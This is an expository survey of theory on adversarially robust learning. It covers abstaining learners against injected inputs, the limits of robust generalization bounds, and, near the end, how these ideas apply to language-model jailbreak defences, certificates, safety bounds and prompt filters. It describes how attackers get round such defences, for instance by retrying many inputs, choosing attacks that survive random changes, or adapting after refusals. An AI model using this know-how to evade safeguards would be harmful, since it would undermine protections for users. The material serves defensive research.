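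Blanchard and colleagues therefore use a count instead of a fraction. Their potential gives each undetermined set of k inputs the weight β^k, with β now well below 1, and adds up the weights. The rule with the ¾ threshold stays the same, but the analysis changes:

- **Mistakes.** A new example can now raise the potential, but by a factor of at most 1 + β. A mistake still lowers it to ¾. Since the potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, there can be at most about 3.5·βT mistakes.
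- **Abstentions.** In any history, at most about 2d/β inputs are such that the learner would abstain on them after seeing all the others. If the adversary fixed its planted inputs in advance, the clean inputs are in random order around them. The i-th clean input is therefore one of these with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

The abstention probabilities sum to order (d/β)·log T, and giving older examples more weight removes the logarithm. Setting β to order T^(α−1) then gives on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. The table shows this trade-off for d = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

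| α | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | 316,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 316 |

Ignoring constants, the two are equal at √(dT), or about 3,200 each. With constants included, the simpler version without age weights is proven to make at most about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 abstentions on clean inputs at β = √(d/T), compared with 480 and 2 when the learner knows μ.

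*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d. Over T rounds, it allows on the order of T^(3/4) mistakes and d²·T^(3/4) abstentions on clean inputs, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and a million rounds, d²·T^(3/4) is larger than T.

None of these learners is practical for large d, because the potential involves sets of up to d past inputs. A million inputs contain more than 10⁵³ sets of ten inputs.

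### Why about √T errors are unavoidable

In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (February 2026), Edelman and Goel proved that a learner that doesn't know μ must make on the order of √T errors, counting both mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs, even for a class of VC dimension 1. In the class they use, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each classifier outputs 1 on the nodes of one path down from the root and 0 everywhere else. This class has VC dimension 1 because no two nodes can receive all four pairs of labels. Two nodes on different branches cannot both be 1, and if one node lies above the other, the upper one cannot be 0 while the lower one is 1.

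The adversary uses a part of the tree in which each node has B = √T children, and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a random path down the tree and makes it the true classifier.
2. It divides the T rounds into B blocks of B rounds. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path, and each block goes one level deeper. Exactly one of the B children has label 1.
3. It picks one block at random. The distribution of inputs in that block is the clean distribution μ, and the adversary plants the inputs of all the other blocks.

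The learner cannot tell which block is clean, so each abstention adds 1/B errors on average. Answering is no better when a child appears for the first time and the one labelled 1 has not yet appeared, because any answer is then wrong with probability at least 1/B, as long as at least two children remain possible. The labels in one block give no information about which child is on the path in the next. A constant fraction of the rounds in each block are of this kind, so the learner makes at least about 0.2 errors per block on average. A million rounds contain 1,000 blocks, which gives about 200 errors.

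A learner that knows the clean distribution μ would recognize the clean block and could abstain in all the others without penalty. The gap between log T and √T therefore comes from not knowing μ.

Blanchard and colleagues extend the construction to every d by running up to d trees side by side with the same clean block. For any budget A between 1 and T/32, a learner either has more than A expected clean abstentions or makes at least min(dT/A, T)/1024 expected mistakes. This lower bound matches their upper bound in d and T but does not determine the constants. For d = 10 and a million rounds, it guarantees only about three errors in total.

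### Adversaries that react

The upper bound for an unknown μ assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes its planted inputs and their rounds before the first round. An adaptive adversary can react to earlier clean inputs and to the learner's answers, although it must decide whether to plant an input before it sees that round's clean draw. The random-order argument fails against an adaptive adversary because it reorders the clean inputs while keeping the planted ones the same, and an adaptive adversary would have planted different inputs after a different order. The bounds for the learner that knows μ do not rely on this argument, so they also hold against adaptive adversaries.

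Yu and Blanchard avoid reordering by running a huge number of learners in parallel. Each learner assumes that a certain small set of rounds was clean and estimates the shattering probabilities from the inputs in those rounds. One of these assumptions is correct, and a voting rule does nearly as well as the learner that made it. An adaptive adversary can still steer V towards a set of classifiers for which the stored inputs give a bad estimate. To rule this out, Yu and Blanchard require a finite reduction dimension. This means that a limited number of labelled examples can cut F down to only polynomially many subclasses that differ in their labels on any n points. Halfspaces have this property.

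Blanchard and colleagues sharpened this method, using GPT 5.6 Pro and GPT 6 Astra to improve parts of the proofs. The table gives the orders of growth known in November 2026:

| Clean distribution | Adversary | Class | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | adaptive | VC dimension d | d·log T | constant |
| Unknown | oblivious | VC dimension d | T^α | d·T^(1−α) |
| Unknown | adaptive | VC dimension 1 | T^α | T^(1−α)·log T |
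| Unknown | adaptive | halfspaces in p dimensions | T^α + p⁵·log⁵ T | p⁵·T^(1−α)·log⁵ T |
| Unknown | adaptive | any finite VC dimension | open | open |

For halfspaces in the plane, Edelman and Goel give a different method, with total error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Their learner looks for small sets of past examples that determine the label of another input, whatever else the adversary adds. Two past points are enough if the learner also knows which one lies further in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The newer bound grows more slowly, as √T, but its extra factor of p⁵·log⁵ T is about 16 million for p = 2 and a million rounds. Ignoring constants and the logarithms in the older bound, the newer bound is smaller only beyond about 10⁷⁶ rounds.

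Both results contrast with a 2021 finding by Avrim Blum and colleagues that halfspaces in the plane are not robustly learnable without abstention if an attacker can add correctly labelled training examples to force an error on a chosen test point. In the injection model, an adversary can also use many planted inputs against one target, but the learner makes only one error as a result.

### Hidden and noisy labels

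In many applications the learner sees the true label only if it answers. For instance, if a filter abstains on an image and nobody reviews it, the image may never be labeled. The learner cannot just store the labels it sees, because its own decisions determine which labels it sees, and the clean examples among them are no longer in random order. Blanchard and colleagues instead store every input without its label and use labels only after mistakes. They also reset V at regular intervals, which limits how many different sets V can be. Against an oblivious adversary, this adds only on the order of d·log³ T abstentions.

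Noisy labels make the problem harder because a single wrong label could make the learner discard the true classifier. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies thresholds when μ is known and each label, including those of planted inputs, flips with a fixed probability η below 1/2. The adversary may plant inputs only where μ has some probability. The learner collects M = 16·log T/(1 − 2η)² labelled examples before it discards any threshold, then drops those that made clearly more errors than the best one. It answers only where all remaining thresholds agree.

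In expectation, the learner makes at most one more mistake than the true threshold and abstains on the order of log² T times on clean inputs. The constants are large. With 10% noise and a million rounds, the bound is about 28,000 abstentions on clean inputs, compared with about 28 for thresholds without noise. Heinzler found it much harder to get good error rates for general classes under noise.

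Heinzler also found an error in the 2023 learner for classes of VC dimension 1 with unknown μ. The original learner could keep making the same kind of mistake on thresholds without lowering its measure of uncertainty. The corrected learner departs from a fixed reference classifier only when the past labels require it, and otherwise follows that classifier or abstains.

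## What does a robust generalization guarantee say about an adaptive attacker?

An adaptive attacker chooses inputs after seeing the model, the defence or earlier responses. Whether a guarantee covers such an attacker depends on who chooses what and in which order. Under guarantees for perturbation sets, the learner must answer every input. The attacker has unlimited knowledge and computing power but cannot choose which input it perturbs. In the injection model, the adversary may plant any input, and the learner protects itself by abstaining.

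### The order of moves

The agnostic theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri describes this sequence:

1. Someone fixes the class F and the perturbation sets U, and the learner knows both.
2. Nature fixes a distribution P, which the learner does not know.
3. The learner receives n independent examples from P and outputs a classifier f.
4. Nature draws a new example (x, y) from P.
5. The attacker replaces x with any point of U(x).

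The theorem bounds the attacker's chance of success in step 5 by R*, the best robust risk in F, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. With δ = 5%, up to one training set in twenty may produce a classifier that violates the bound, and the theorem does not identify which ones.

A robust generalization guarantee covers every adaptive attack that stays within U(x). Robust risk already assumes that the attacker finds a misclassified point in U(x) whenever one exists, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker acts after f is fixed and knows f, the training data, the learner's code and the answers to any number of earlier queries.

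This holds only while f stays fixed. If a developer retrains the classifier on inputs that users submit, an attacker can influence the training sample, and the examples are no longer independent draws from P.

For every perturbation set U there is a learner that succeeds, but the learner uses U during training, so the theorem does not provide one classifier that withstands every U.

### Who picks the starting input?

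In step 4 the starting input is random, so an attacker who can try many starting inputs has a much better chance of causing an error. With a robust risk of 1%, the probability that 1,000 independent inputs include at least one that the attacker can turn into an error is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or about 99.996%. Finding the first such input takes 100 tries on average, and the attacker can then submit the same altered input repeatedly.

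To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries below 5%, the robust risk has to be about 0.005%. In the realizable setting, with d = 10, δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, guaranteeing that risk takes about 250,000 examples, compared with 260 for a robust risk of 5%. In the agnostic setting, the bound never falls below R*, the lowest robust risk in the hypothesis class, so more data may not be enough.

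*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by what they are allowed to submit. The last column of the table applies these categories to the theorem.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Does a bound on robust risk apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A random input with changes nobody can notice | none found | yes, if U(x) contains all such changes |
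| A random input with any changes that preserve its content | a pirated broadcast of a boxing match | only if U(x) contains all such changes |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | a disguised face at a guarded entrance | no |
| Any input with a required content or function | spam, malware | no |
| Any input at all | an attempt to unlock a stolen phone | no |

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers had to keep their changes unnoticeable. A spammer, for example, writes the whole message, so there is no starting input to perturb.

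An attacker may not need to alter images. Bunzel reports that robust CIFAR-10 networks misclassify 12.5% of unaltered images on average, about 7.6 percentage points more than comparable ordinary networks. An attacker who submits random unaltered images until the network misclassifies one therefore needs about 8 tries against a robust network and about 20 against an ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a system should be considered less secure if its defence increases error on unaltered test images.

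Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees. He argues that for security the frequency of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. He recommends weighting ordinary and robust error by how often attackers are likely to be present. For example, the transformer of Wu and colleagues has an error of 5.6% on ordinary inputs and 26.2% under attack, while the best ordinary network has 0.5% and close to 100%. If attackers receive random starting inputs, the transformer makes fewer errors overall once attacks make up more than about 6.5% of all inputs.

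Bounds that allow arbitrary inputs exist for classifiers that may abstain, as in PQ learning.

### Other ways the guarantee lapses

A bound for one perturbation set U implies nothing about a larger one. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they allowed larger changes that left the digit recognizable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Learners that query an attack oracle don't need an explicit description of U, but their guarantees still cover only the attacks the oracle can represent.

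If the distribution of examples shifts by a total variation distance of t, the robust risk rises by at most t. A classifier with 1% robust risk could therefore have up to 11% after a shift of 0.1. This bound is useful for small natural changes but not against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because the distance can then be close to 1.

If the labelling rule changes on 3% of inputs, the robust risk under the new rule can be up to 3 percentage points higher, and the old training data don't show which inputs changed. Labels can also change within U(x), as Bartoldson and colleagues found for some attacked CIFAR-10 images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on one defence, with perturbations within 8/255, often led people to make mistakes similar to the model's.

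The theorem compares the learner with the best member of F, which may itself have high robust risk. The best published CIFAR-10 networks have a robust error of about 26%. If the best member of some class with d = 10 had the same robust risk, then n = 12,000, δ = 0.05 and C = 1 would give a bound of 27.8% on the learner's robust risk. The learner could satisfy this bound while an attacker still succeeded on more than a quarter of random inputs.

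### Three kinds of evidence

Developers rarely rely on a theorem alone. They can also measure robustness on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training.

| Evidence | What it requires | Relation to the true robust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization bound | training data and a bound on the complexity of the class or the learner | at or above it, with confidence 1 − δ | usually above 100% for large networks |
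| Certified error on held-out data | fresh examples and a program that proves robustness | at or above it, up to sampling error | high for networks that are hard to verify |
| Error under known attacks | fresh examples and attack programs | at or below it, up to sampling error | a stronger attack may raise it |

A certificate for an example x is a proof that f gives the correct label at every point of U(x). Certified accuracy is the share of examples for which a verification program finds such a proof. The program may fail to find a proof for an example on which f is robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

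On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists a certified accuracy of 40.4% for SortNet and 35.8% for its own method, which reaches 65.1% at 2/255. Making these networks easy to verify lowers their accuracy. SortNet's accuracy on unaltered images is 54.8% at 8/255, while the best adversarially trained networks exceed 90% on unaltered images and keep about 74% under attack.

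The step from a test set to new examples is short. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average over n independent examples exceeds the true average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence,

t = √( ln 20 / 20,000 ) = 0.0122.

SortNet's true certified accuracy is therefore at least about 39.2%, regardless of the network's size. The calculation assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the network. If a developer picks the best of 100 networks on the same test set, the margin grows from 1.2 points to about 1.9.

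Some bounds can be computed from training data alone, without a test set, but they are less developed for robust risk than for ordinary risk. PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to predictors with random weights, grow with the distance between the weight distribution after training and one fixed in advance. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) obtains bounds below 100% on the ordinary risk of neural networks on CIFAR-10. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses the same approach to certify performance under attack, but only for linear regression.

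Testing a model against known attacks can underestimate its robust error, because an attack can miss errors. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that were less robust than reported. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many supposedly robust models scored significantly lower under AutoAttack. If a defence scores better against a strictly more powerful attacker, that is a warning sign that the evaluation missed errors, because the stronger attacker could always use the weaker one's attack.

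An attack can also overstate robust error if it makes changes that U does not allow. The note on self-ensembles found that an earlier evaluation reporting almost no robustness had used changes of up to 160/255 instead of 8/255.

The theorem's main restriction also applies to certified and attacked accuracy on held-out data. Both average over random starting inputs, so an attacker with 1,000 tries has the same advantage here.

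### What carries over to language models?

Defining a language model's robustness requires specifying the possible inputs and outputs, the admissible attacks, and the attacker's goals and their consequences, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have no agreed way to do this. Whether an output is harmful is partly a matter of judgment, any prompt might elicit a harmful output, and training sets cover so much of the internet that an independent test set hardly exists.

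In image classification, U(x) contains only images with the same label as x, since replacing a cat with a dog would not be an interesting attack. Harmful text from a language model is undesirable whatever the prompt, so *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) replaces the label with a function that returns 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for others, and requires the model to avoid harmful outputs for every prompt.

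If U(x) contains every prompt, it is the same set for every x, so the robust risk of a model that always gives the same output to the same prompt is either 0 or 1. There is no average over starting inputs to estimate, so sample complexity in the usual sense loses its meaning. Existing work avoids this by either restricting the attacks or replacing the worst prompt with a random one.

#### Restricting the attacks

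*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who add a limited amount of text to the end of a prompt. It proves a bound with a term of order √M_test / M_train, where M_train and M_test are the lengths of the added text in training and testing. In this term, doubling the training length offsets a fourfold increase in the test length.

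The theorem concerns a much simpler system. The "prompt" is a list of examples from a linear regression task, the inputs are Gaussian, and the model is a transformer with one linear layer. The attacker may shift each added example by a limited distance, and the loss is the squared prediction error. Training minimizes the average loss over the whole distribution of tasks, not a finite sample, so the bound describes generalization from one attack length to another.

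In their experiments on five real language models, training against additions of 20 tokens (the units of text a model processes) reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case. This supports the relation between training and attack lengths for one family of attacks, but an adaptive attacker can use a different one.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a related bound for training that perturbs the vectors representing the text. The proof also relies on a linear model, whose internal vectors may have no more dimensions than the input examples. The bound includes a constant term that does not shrink.

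Certificates also need a restricted attack set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives a certificate for a defence that combines a model's answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt. The certificate assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. An attacker who knows the defence has reason to look for attacks that still work after such changes.

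*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that randomly altering prompts becomes a less suitable defence as requests get longer. The paper computes a certified radius, which measures how much an attacker can change a prompt without defeating the defence. When the experimenters repeated each request up to five times, the gap between the best radius the noise allows and the larger radius implied by human judgment grew from 0.02 to 6.64, because the noise more often erased the words that showed a request to be harmful.

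#### Replacing the worst prompt with a random one

For a fixed prompt, one can sample many outputs and count the harmful ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for a proportion. If 10,000 independent outputs include no harmful ones, the probability of a harmful output is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The paper's main method searches for likely harmful outputs and gives a proven lower bound on that probability, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

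*BEAVER* (2025) estimates the share of risky prompts in a distribution by drawing 300 prompts and computing guaranteed bounds on the model's behaviour for each. Hoeffding's inequality gives this estimate a margin of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. On a test of whether models reveal leaked email addresses, the intervals for the five models overlapped, so the data could not show that any of them leaked less. *BEAVER* counts prompts that the verifier cannot settle as not risky, so the estimate may be too low.

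A model that answers billions of prompts may fail even if each failure is very unlikely. With a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, a million independent queries produce at least one harmful output with probability 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such risks from small tests:

1. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour.
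2. They convert p to the score −log(−log p) and keep the ten highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. They extend the line to the rarer, riskier queries expected in a larger deployment.

The method uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that adversaries do not adapt. An attacker who changes queries after each refusal violates both assumptions.

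#### Filters and generated answers

The theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri covers a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless if U(x) is the set of rewordings that preserve the request. But RERM would need to check every rewording of each training prompt, and the attacker would still choose the request. Ball and Gluch (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have no efficient prompt filter that works.

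For generated answers, Gluch and colleagues replace the label with an error oracle, a function that determines whether an answer is valid for a given input. Their definition requires the defender to answer natural inputs well, whereas a model that refuses every prompt would satisfy a rule that only forbids harmful outputs. Their results concern specially constructed tasks and do not give a sample-complexity bound for a general class of language models.
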